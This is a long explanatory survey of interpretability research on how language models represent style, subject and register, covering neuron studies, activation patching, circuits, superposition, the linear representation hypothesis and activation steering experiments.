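A single neuron also usually doesn't determine a layer's prediction by itself. A typical token activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction matched none of its neurons' top predictions. Changing how a model writes would therefore require changing many neurons together.

The neuron for television shows is a good example of how a model represents subject. The study had little chance of finding a neuron for register, because nearly all Wikipedia articles share the same register and the students sorted patterns only into shallow and semantic ones. In 2026 the key-value account is still a common way to explain what feed-forward layers do, although it describes individual neurons better than their combined effect.

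### Single neurons

A more direct approach is to look for neurons that correspond to concepts people already have names for. Striking examples came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the images that activated each neuron most and generated new ones to activate it strongly. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Olah described two more in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*: a neuron for morning that responded to alarm clocks and pancakes, and one for yellow that responded to the written word "banana".

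Some of CLIP's neurons responded to art styles, which made it seem more plausible that a model could have a neuron for a style of writing. Others allowed crude control of the model's output. One neuron responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI reported that forcing it to activate could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. But OpenAI could not find a neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP could often identify photographs taken there. The researchers suspected that CLIP represented the city as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated way.

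*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) describes a method for finding the neurons BERT uses to recall particular facts. The model fills in a blank, such as the capital of a country. The method raises one neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adds up how much this increases the probability of the right answer. Neurons with the highest totals count as knowledge neurons for that fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

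This is a simple case of turning something inside a language model up and down. It works because a fact has a single right answer to measure, which formality lacks. The researchers note that even knowledge can be expressed less directly than by filling in a blank. Others have since questioned whether these neurons store knowledge, notably in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024).

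In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) raised an objection that applies to all studies that name a neuron after the examples that activate it most. They studied the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, which they called neurons, although these are not hidden units in a feed-forward layer. Among questions from Quora, those that gave number 221 its highest values were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking out or handing over objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for number 221, but that meaning would have depended on which collection they used.

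To see how common this was, the team looked at the top ten sentences for 25 of the numbers without knowing which sets were real and which were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the real sets and 14% of the random ones. But each number had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random directions in BERT's vector space also seemed meaningful, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

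Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region of BERT's vector space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, whether or not the direction represents anything. The four collections also differ in register. A direction that seems to represent conversation in novels might pick out something else in legal documents, so a direction thought to represent a register needs to be tested on several kinds of text. Geva and colleagues used only Wikipedia, so their patterns would need the same test.

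The team did find some directions with a consistent effect. For about 2% of the pairs of a number and a word that they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the number rose, which is far more than chance would produce.

Research on knowledge neurons has continued. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), for instance, extends the search to models that process images. Most other researchers turned from neurons to directions after 2021, although there was a partial return to neurons in 2026.

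### Swapping activations between two texts

Examples can suggest what a part of a model represents, but showing what that part does requires an intervention. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed mediation analysis from medical statistics. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, or indirectly by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin, and mediation analysis separates these two effects. In a language model, the text corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

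Their example was gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. They measured the bias as the ratio of the two:

y = P(he) / P(she) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 31.5 / 2.4 ≈ 13.1. The total effect of the change is the relative increase:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To measure the part of the effect that goes through one component, they gave GPT-2 the original text about the nurse but set that component to the value it had when "man" replaced "nurse". The resulting change in y is the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they used "man" in the text and held the component at its value for "nurse".

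A few components accounted for most of the effect. On a test where the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 changed the bias as much as swapping all of them. The first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Changing a small fraction of the numbers in the layers' vectors also had as much effect as changing all of them, and most of that fraction was in the embedding and the first layer.

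A researcher could study register in the same way, by giving the model a formal and an informal opening to the same message, measuring P(cannot) / P(can't) after each, and then swapping components one at a time. This would identify which components affect the choice between those two words, but not what those components represent. Contractions are also only one of the many things that change with register, so the researcher would need many such contrasts to find out whether the same components govern all of them.

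Researchers later applied activation swapping to directions, replacing only the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace. This led to a dispute about whether such swaps can make a direction look important when the model does not normally use it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the misleading cases came from how Makelov et al. had trained and evaluated the method. As of 2026, swapping activations, now usually called activation patching, is still one of the main ways to test causal claims about models.

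### Circuits

The most ambitious approach was to work out the algorithm that the weights implement. Researchers at OpenAI, led by Olah, had begun this with InceptionV1, a network that recognizes objects in images. They used the word "circuit" for a group of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron detects wheels and another in the next layer detects cars. Since cars have wheels at the bottom, the weights from the wheel neuron to the car neuron should be positive for the lower part of the image and not elsewhere, and one can check this by reading them. The team understood the circuits that detect curves well enough to write their weights by hand.

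In October 2021 Olah, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote a prompt for researchers seeking grants from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy published it as *Interpretability* (2021). Olah asked for work towards turning trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could find safety problems nobody had thought to test for.

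Projects had to map the parameters of standard, widely used networks to the algorithms they implement. They were not supposed to assume in advance what a network computes. A thorough account of a small part of a network was better than a looser account of the whole, but the methods also needed a plausible way of eventually explaining an entire network, given enough human effort. Most other methods available in 2021 fell short of these standards. A probe finds only what its designer looks for, and mediation analysis locates an effect without identifying the algorithm behind it.

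Olah's prompt proposed three directions for research. One was to keep finding features and circuits, which was likely to produce results and would gradually add up to an understanding of a whole network. Another was to scale the work to larger models. The largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has 3.5 million times as many. Olah hoped that regularities in the networks would close some of the gap. In the early layers of image networks, many neurons are rotated or resized copies of each other, and recognizing this can simplify a circuit as much as fiftyfold. He imagined that most neurons in a language model might belong to a couple of large families, one of which stores facts.

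The remaining direction concerned neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. An auditor can conclude that a model is biased if its neuron for "female" excites a neuron for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor". It is hard to know what to conclude when a neuron that responds to wheels, women and trees excites one that responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls.

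The prompt also listed questions of particular interest about language models: what determines whether a model writes true or false statements, whether it deliberately deceives its users, how far it represents people's mental states, how it learns from examples in its input, and how it stores facts. None was about style or register. The programme's purpose was to find dangerous behaviour, so control over writing would at best be a by-product.

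Two months later, Elhage and colleagues applied the circuits approach to small transformers without feed-forward layers. In a one-layer model, they could multiply an attention head's matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a table showing, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one raises or lowers the score of the other as the next token. A second table shows which earlier tokens the head attends to from each current token. With both tables, they could describe everything the head does without running the model on any text.

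The tables revealed three-token rules. For example, "mind" becomes more likely when the current word is "in" and "keep" appears earlier in the text. The tables also explained a type of mistake. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one part of the head determines which token it attends to and a separate part determines what it copies.

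In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The first head records at each position which token came just before. The second finds an earlier position where the preceding token matches the current one, and makes the token there more likely. If a prompt contains a letter ending "Yours faithfully", and the model later writes "Yours", this pair of heads raises the score of "faithfully". Elhage and colleagues called the second head an induction head. This mechanism may explain part of why example letters in a prompt help, but repeating a phrase is much simpler than choosing new words in the same register.

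In 2026 researchers can trace parts of the computation in much larger models, but nobody can fully explain how any large language model works.

### More features than neurons

Olah's prompt gave one theory, the superposition hypothesis, of why individual neurons respond to unrelated things. A network might benefit from representing more features than it has neurons, and it could do so by giving the features overlapping directions.

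Consider a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. A network could still fit in three features by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. Let the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃ and directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, each of length 1, so that the vector is

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃

To read a feature's strength, the network multiplies h by the feature's direction. Because any two of the directions have a product of −½, this gives

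f₁ · h = a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the network reads 1 for it and −½ for each of the others. A neuron that sets negative values to zero removes these errors. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the network reads only ½ for each of them. Superposition therefore works well if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, since hardly any text is about both cricket and organic chemistry.

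Two random directions among GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.01 or less, so the model could store many times more than 12,288 features with little interference between any two. Each neuron would then respond to several features, which fits the 3.6 patterns per neuron that Geva and colleagues found but doesn't prove the theory.

If the hypothesis is right, raising one neuron's activation would usually change several properties of the text, so controlling formality would require adjusting the model's activations along a direction instead. This could also slightly disturb other properties whose directions overlap with the one for formality. Formality might be harder to store this way than a rare topic, because every text has some degree of formality, so its direction would always be active.

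Olah's prompt asked whether one could "unfold" a network into a larger one whose neurons each had a single meaning. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, had already tried something related on BERT. They assumed that each activation vector x is a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Φα

Each column of the matrix Φ is a direction, and α lists how strongly each direction is present. There are more columns than x has dimensions, so many different combinations would fit. To choose one, they minimized

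‖x − Φα‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ, with no αᵢ below zero

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing x, and the second favours using few directions. Their program used vectors from all of BERT's layers, with no features specified in advance, and alternated between finding the best α for a batch of vectors and improving Φ.

Some of the resulting directions responded to only one sense of a word. One responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the country", but not as the opposite of "right". At layer 4, its strength alone identified the verb with a score of 96.5 on a standard measure of accuracy, slightly better than the 96.3 scored by a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

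Other directions were closer to what someone controlling a model's writing would want. One was for lists of nouns, one for the opening of a biography, and one for introducing a person by job and name before reporting their opinion, as reviewers and journalists do. These are small components of a register, and a control for the register of music journalism might combine several of them.

Yun and colleagues looked at top examples, as the neuron studies did, but they also tested one direction on sentences they had altered or written themselves. That direction responded to strings of adjectives, such as "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" in an album review.

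| Change to the text | Strength |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| A new sentence with three adjectives in a row | 7.9 |
| Neutral adjectives such as "electronic" | 6.2 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

The direction also activates on the pattern in new sentences, so it isn't just a product of the original collection of text. Neutral adjectives activated it less than positive or negative ones, so it also depends on what the adjectives mean. It seems to combine a grammatical habit with the expression of an opinion. Yun and colleagues did not try adding the direction to BERT's activations, so it is unknown whether strengthening it would have made the model produce more adjectives.

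Sparse autoencoders, which do dictionary learning by training a second network, later became one of the most prominent ways to search for features in large models and are still in use in 2026.

### The models researchers could open

Almost none of this was possible with GPT-3, since outside researchers did not have its weights. At best, they could study open models and hope that the results carried over. The volunteer research group EleutherAI released one such model, GPT-J, in June 2021. It had 6 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about 29 times as many. Most of the published work used much smaller models. Vig and colleagues experimented on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and Geva and colleagues studied one with 247 million.

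Researchers had some reason to expect the results to carry over. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that image networks with different designs and training data often develop the same features, and even the same circuits. But he also said that CLIP's most abstract neurons were unlike anything his team had seen in earlier models. If larger language models also develop new kinds of features, some of the features GPT-3 relied on to keep its writing in a given register might not exist in any model that researchers could look inside.

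## How do language models represent style, subject and register?

By 2026 several groups had searched openly available models for representations of properties of writing, usually assuming that a model represents each property as a direction in its activations. The evidence that models have such representations, and use them, is strongest for the language a model writes in, which is easy to measure. It is fairly good for informality and for how much a text reads like a story, and weaker for style. Researchers have paid much less attention to the finer registers that linguists describe, such as the methods sections of medical articles.

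### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Its usual form comes from a 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 612 papers that had used the term by the end of 2025. The hypothesis treats an activation vector as a sum:

h = h₀ + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

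This is the sum from the superposition example plus a constant h₀, where each f is a feature's direction and each a is its intensity. Doubling a feature's intensity doubles the length of its vector, and the vectors of features that occur together add up.

Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition mixed the claim that every feature has a single dimension with the claim that features scale and add in the way just described. He considers the second claim much more important, because a feature that needs several dimensions could still scale and add.

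The message "bank's charged me twice, ugh" is both informal and about finance. If f₁ is the direction for informality and f₂ the direction for finance, the hypothesis predicts that h contains a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, whatever else it contains. Subtracting the vector for a formal version of the same message from h should therefore leave a multiple of f₁, and a similar pair of messages about cooking should give the same direction. Adding more of f₁ to h should make the text more informal but keep it about finance.

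The last prediction is safest if the two directions are at right angles. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats this as a further, stronger property, and notes that it rarely holds perfectly. Suppose the directions lie in a plane, with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). To read the two intensities without interference, one needs two other vectors:

r₁ = (1, −0.75), which gives r₁ · f₁ = 1 and r₁ · f₂ = 0

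r₂ = (0, 1.25), which gives r₂ · f₁ = 0 and r₂ · f₂ = 1

A well-trained probe for informality would find something like r₁. Adding r₁ to the activations would raise the informality reading by 1.56 but lower the finance reading by 0.94, whereas adding f₁ would raise informality by 1 and leave finance unchanged. So a vector that works well for reading a property can be the wrong one to add. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of vector for this reason, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the claim that a linear probe can read a property is a separate hypothesis.

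The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is probably false. For example, some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that such circles can arise from simple linear features, but it also describes features that may store a value such as a coordinate, so doubling such a feature would change the value instead of making the feature stronger. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers can test the claim only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

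How well a probe works can depend heavily on how the property it looks for is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. If a search for a formality direction fails, the reason might likewise be that the model represents writing using different categories from the ones linguists use.

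### Separating style from subject

The main difficulty in all this research is that style and subject occur together, both in the texts models learn from and in the texts researchers use to look for directions. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, state the problem formally. An author a writes about content c with probability Cₐ(c), and expresses it as the text t with probability Sₐ(t | c). The probability of getting that text from that author is

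Tₐ(t) = Σ Cₐ(c) Sₐ(t | c), summed over all contents c

The author's style is S, but researchers can only collect samples from T.

Registers have the same problem. Suppose that 80% of the contracts in a collection are about money, compared with 10% of the text messages, and that finance has an intensity of 1 in every text about money. If the linear hypothesis holds and nothing else differs, then

average(contracts) − average(messages) = d f_formal + 0.7 f_finance

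where d is the difference in formality. Adding this vector to a note about lunch would make the note more formal, but would also push it towards money.

The most direct remedy is to compare texts with the same content. For languages, researchers can use translations. For styles, they usually have a language model paraphrase a text, but it is hard to get a paraphrase that changes only one thing. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite passages to reverse one aspect of their style, such as making figurative language literal. GPT-4.1 then scored 200 rewrites per aspect on how much each of the six aspects had changed.

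| Aspect the rewrite should change | Rewrites in which it changed most |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% |
| Tone | 93.5% |
| Syntax | 87.0% |
| Perspective | 63.5% |
| Figurative language | 50.5% |
| Structure | 25.5% |

The rewrites for structure did little better than picking an aspect at random, which would be right about 17% of the time. Reorganizing an argument tends to change its tone, syntax and vocabulary too, whereas swapping a few words can leave the rest of a text unchanged.

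Another approach is to train a model to place texts by the same author close together. If the texts are on different topics, the model can't rely on their subject. Kim and Jurgens (2026) studied models trained to group texts by author in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*. For each style instruction, such as to use humour or short, punchy words, they had language models answer many different questions. When they plotted the vectors for these answers, the answers grouped by instruction. But the vectors come from separate models trained to recognize style, so they don't show that a language model uses such a representation when it writes.

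Wang and colleagues instead try to find the content and remove it. They have a language model reduce each passage to plain statements, and train a LoRA correction on these statements. The directions to which this correction responds most strongly form the columns of a matrix V. Then they train a second correction on the original passages, after removing those directions from the activations x that enter the corrected layers:

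x ← x − VVᵀx

Wang and colleagues identify a text's author from a language model's activations after removing only the strongest content directions. They remove only these because they think the activations separate style and content only partly. Earlier methods that removed content more aggressively also lost information that helped to identify the author. On collections of literature, social media and news, Wang and colleagues' method identified authors up to 29% more accurately than the best earlier method.

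### Language identity

The language a model writes in is a useful standard of comparison because researchers can measure it by counting characters. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used 10,000 or 20,000 translated sentence pairs from United Nations documents to find the direction that best separated two languages. Srivastav then added this direction to the activations of seven models, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters each, and generated 1.32 million texts in total.

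Any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes, so Srivastav also added random vectors of the same length. These are the results at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba:

| Vector added | Chinese characters when pushing from English to Chinese | Chinese characters when pushing from Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | 89.0% |
| Random | 2.7% | 86.6% |
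| Language direction | 99.4% | 0.1% |

Removing the direction had less effect. When Qwen was writing Chinese, removing it in the early and middle layers changed little, although removing it in the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters to 17.6%. So adding the direction is enough to switch languages, but at most layers the model can keep writing in the same language without it. The model probably represents the language in other ways too.

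Switching a model's language can also make its answers less accurate. With a moderate push towards Chinese, Qwen reasoned in Chinese on 98% of 200 school science questions, but its accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because it gave more answers in an invalid format. With a strong push, it produced Chinese every time but never gave a valid answer. Asking for Chinese in the prompt worked on only 70.5% of the questions, but accuracy fell only to 85.5%.

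Srivastav also had a language model compare steered and unsteered responses without knowing which was which. Even in one of the most successful settings, only 13 of 18 responses kept their original facts. Changing a text's language should preserve all of its content, so this result is discouraging for using steering to change style.

### Informal register

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for a representation of informality in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. To avoid just detecting slang words, they chose words with both a literal and a slang meaning. "Fire", for example, appears in one sentence about London burning and another praising a film. They collected 8,621 such sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian.

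They then used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features, in this case chosen from 131,072. They scored each feature i by how much more often it was active on the slang uses:

Δᵢ = P(i is active | slang) − P(i is active | literal)

At layer 20, ten features were among the top 100 in all three languages. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the number of shared features averaged 0.74 and never exceeded 7.

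No single feature was a good detector of slang. One of the best was active on only 24% of slang tokens, although 97% of the tokens it was active on were slang. Most of the top features were also specific to one language, so the features shared across languages are a small part of what the model represents about slang.

To test whether the ten features affect writing, Kialy and colleagues averaged their directions and added the result while Gemma completed 20 short openings in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In the six languages not used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic, average formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. Random features did not have this effect. Gemma also used slang native to each language, such as "so good" in English and "бомба" ("a blast") in Russian when praising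 a film.

This is good evidence that the features influence informality, but the control is much looser than control over which language the model writes in. The correlation between the strength of the push and the formality rating ranged from −0.33 to −0.51, so strength explains at most about a quarter of the variation between completions. Pushing towards informality produced most of the change, and about 10% of completions switched to another language, usually English. The automatic ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62).

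Even when the words are the same, slang and literal uses can differ in more than register. Calling a film "fire" praises it, so some of these features could represent approval. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses can differ in meaning, topic and emotion. They doubt that register can ever be completely separated from meaning, since people adopt a register partly by choosing what to say. They also point out that slang is only one part of informal language, which tends to have looser syntax.

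A scale from formal to informal leaves out most of what Biber and Conrad mean by register. A contract and a research article are both formal, but a contract binds two parties and a research article reports results to specialists. A model might represent each register with its own direction, or it might represent both by combining smaller features, such as the one Yun and colleagues found in BERT for introducing people by job and name. Lee and colleagues' table of evidence on linear representations covers properties such as sentiment, gender, truthfulness and political perspective, but no registers. Researchers could test finer registers by writing up the same facts as a methods section, a press release and a text message, and using random controls like Srivastav's.

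### Style

Tran and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each of several aspects of an author's style. They took the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the author's own passage and subtracted its activations on the rewrites described above. The resulting directions shared a large component. After the researchers removed it, the directions kept 63% of their length on average, and 60% of the pairs pointed partly against each other.

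Both the shared component and the remainders affected what the model wrote. Adding only the shared component gave a score of 0.267 for similarity to the author's style. Including the remainders raised this to 0.339, and reversing them lowered it to 0.153. A single direction therefore misses part of an author's style, and averaging the directions cancels some of what distinguishes them.

It is less certain that the shared component represents the author. Each direction comes from comparing a person's writing with a language model's paraphrase of it, so the shared component could partly represent the difference between human and machine writing. Tran and colleagues accept that it may reflect the model that wrote the paraphrases.

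In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) studied metaphor, one element of style, in seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used short sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "The wit is dry" and "The skin is dry". In a plot of the activations at the full stop, a straight line could roughly separate the metaphorical sentences from the literal ones.

Reading the property was much easier than changing it. Li and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B classify literal adjectives as metaphorical. Adding the difference between the average metaphorical and literal activations had an effect of 0.471 on a normalized scale. Adding the direction from a probe trained to tell the two kinds of sentence apart had an effect of only 0.051. This is the problem with r₁ in the finance example.

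The effect on longer output was weaker. Li and colleagues had the models explain what an adjective meant in a sentence. Adding the average difference to push them towards metaphor turned 26 to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, depending on the model. Pushing towards literal meaning worked 3 to 28% of the time. With the push towards metaphor, Llama's explanation of "icy" pavement changed from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly". Llama had misread a literal sentence, which is different from writing a metaphor about pavement. The direction affects how models interpret words, but the experiment does not show that it could make a story or poem more metaphorical.

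*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for neurons associated with literary prose in GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model. It compared the model's activations on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" with those on an imitation by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 83% differed significantly in activation between the two texts. Enkhbayar then took the neurons in one layer that best distinguished the texts and set them to zero while the model wrote. Zeroing one neuron lowered a score for literary style by 13%, but zeroing 50 raised it from 0.793 to 0.997.

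Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to a style in existing text need not produce that style. The conclusion is plausible, and the metaphor probe results also suggest it, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The score combines only short words, sentence length and commas. Strengthening the supposedly literary neurons also led to shorter words and more commas, so the score may partly measure how much the intervention disturbed the model. Enkhbayar used only one human text and did not compare the result with the effect of removing random neurons. The paper also gives the largest difference between the two texts as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

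### Subject and story

A text's subject is easy to detect in activations, as Aharoni and Goldberg's clusters showed, but a broad subject may not have its own feature. Anthropic had Claude pick out texts relevant to subjects such as brain science, then checked whether the feature associated with each subject was active. The results gave some evidence that several features together represent a broad subject. Someone who changed only one of those features might miss part of the subject.

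A text can keep its subject while changing from an explanation to a story. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, scored how narrative a passage is by averaging ratings from 1 to 5 for characters who act and experience things, a clear sequence of events, and a vivid world. They searched three models for attention heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on passages with higher scores. They found these components using 13,530 passages rated by a language model and tested them on 394 rated by people.

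In the test, they removed each group of components and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each passage. The table gives the correlation between this increase in error and how narrative the passage was.

| Components removed | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

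Removing the same number of random components gave correlations between −0.06 and 0.07, so the models use the selected neurons and features when they process stories. But some of the original association comes from differences between genres. Within a single genre, the correlation between the components' activity and the narrative score was much lower, at 0.10 to 0.21 for fables and 0.34 to 0.45 for historical texts.

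Liu and colleagues also tested how removing features affects writing, using 450 pairs of prompts that asked for a story or an explanation about the same thing. Removing 1,211 features from Llama, about 0.1% of the total, lowered its writing's rating for characters by 1.53 points, while removing random features lowered it by 0.06. The ratings for events and world fell by 1.20 and 1.03. Three of the researchers read 90 pairs of stories without knowing which features had been removed. In 78 pairs, the majority judged the story written with random features removed to be more narrative than the one written with the selected features removed.

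When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a cyclist who swerved to avoid a car and fell off. Without the features most closely associated with characters, it still wrote about repairing a bicycle but no longer told a story, beginning "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

Removing features was less precise at separating the elements of a story. Taking out the character features lowered Llama's rating for events by 2.02 points, more than the 1.59 points from taking out the event features. Automatic descriptions of many of the features mention punctuation or the ends of sentences, so some may respond to surface patterns in stories. Llama sometimes wrote no story, only a reply such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance", but ratings still dropped when Liu and colleagues excluded short and broken outputs. They only removed features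 and did not test whether strengthening them would turn an explanation into a story.

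## Can a concept be turned up or down while the model writes?

Researchers can make a language model write more angrily, more often about weddings or in a different language by changing its activations while it writes. A stronger change often has a stronger effect, so in a limited sense a concept can be turned up or down. Doing this without affecting anything else is much harder, because strong changes damage the text and a vector meant for one concept often affects others too.

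### Holding neurons at a fixed value

In an early example, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network rather than a transformer. A recurrent network reads text in order and updates a running summary, which in this case consisted of 4,096 numbers. They trained it for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, and its only task was to predict the next character.

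The team then trained a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using these numbers. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the classifier relied on surprisingly few of the numbers, and that one tracked sentiment by itself. On a set of film reviews, this "sentiment neuron" alone was enough to classify 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 numbers.

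To control what the network wrote, the researchers held the neuron at 1 or −1 throughout. At 1, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it called a product "A waste of time and money". Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, such as "Great little item".

*Interpretability and feature representations* later found that removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier's ability to detect sentiment, and that 100 random neurons worked better than the sentiment neuron. The network must therefore have represented sentiment in many places, but a single neuron can still be a convenient place to intervene on a concept represented this way.

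Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, looked for similar neurons in GPT-2, following *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020). They defined a concept by two sets of 100 to 1,000 sentences each, one with the concept and one without. They scored each neuron by how well its highest activation in each sentence separated the two sets, and called the best-scoring neurons expert units.

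While GPT-2 wrote, they held the best k units at their usual values for the concept, whatever the text was about:

zₘ = average of zₘ over the sentences that contain the concept

Here zₘ is the activation of unit m. The number of units determines how strong the effect is. The table shows how the largest model tested continued "Once upon a time" using the units for "bird".

| Units held | What GPT-2 wrote about |
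|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who used to teach English |
| 40 | Valuable treasures and a horse |
| 60 | An invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | Ancestors who "rode about on chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | "bird bird bird bird" |

Suau and colleagues found that 40 units were too few and 200 were too many, although 200 is only 0.048% of the units they analysed. Within that range, the control was fairly specific. It could distinguish "lead" the metal from a lead in a race, because the example sentences used the word in only one sense. For 1,037 openings that mentioned an occupation, they also made GPT-2 equally likely to continue with "she" or "he". This typically took about 15 units, and the text had lower perplexity than text produced with FUDGE or PPLM.

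The concepts in these experiments were mostly dictionary senses of words. Formality depends on features spread across a whole text, so it's unclear how well the method would work for it.

### From one sentence to a steering vector

Holding a neuron at a fixed value also erases anything else that the neuron was recording about the text. Activation steering avoids this by adding a vector to the existing activations:

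h′ = h + αv

The methods differ mainly in how they find v. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found it by optimization. They chose a target sentence x, started from a random vector v, and adjusted v to make GPT-2 as likely as possible to write that sentence:

maximize Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, v)

GPT-2's weights stayed frozen. PPLM also uses gradients, but it recalculates its changes before every token, whereas here one vector has to make GPT-2 produce the whole sentence.

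Adding a vector to make GPT-2 produce a target sentence worked almost perfectly in the middle of the network. With the vector added at layer 6 of 12, and only at the first token, the output scored 99.8 out of 100 for overlap with the target sentences. With a vector added just before the unembedding, it scored 6.7. A vector added that late shifts the scores for possible next words in the same way at every position, so it can't make different words likely in the right order.

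To get a vector for sentiment rather than for a single sentence, Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from restaurant reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then added the difference to the vector for a new sentence at several strengths. "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1, became repetitive text about a bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. The sentiment changed while the subject stayed the same, but the change was abrupt.

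Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, removed the need for optimization. They ran two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer:

v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

This method is called activation addition. With this vector, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult instead wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2's outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

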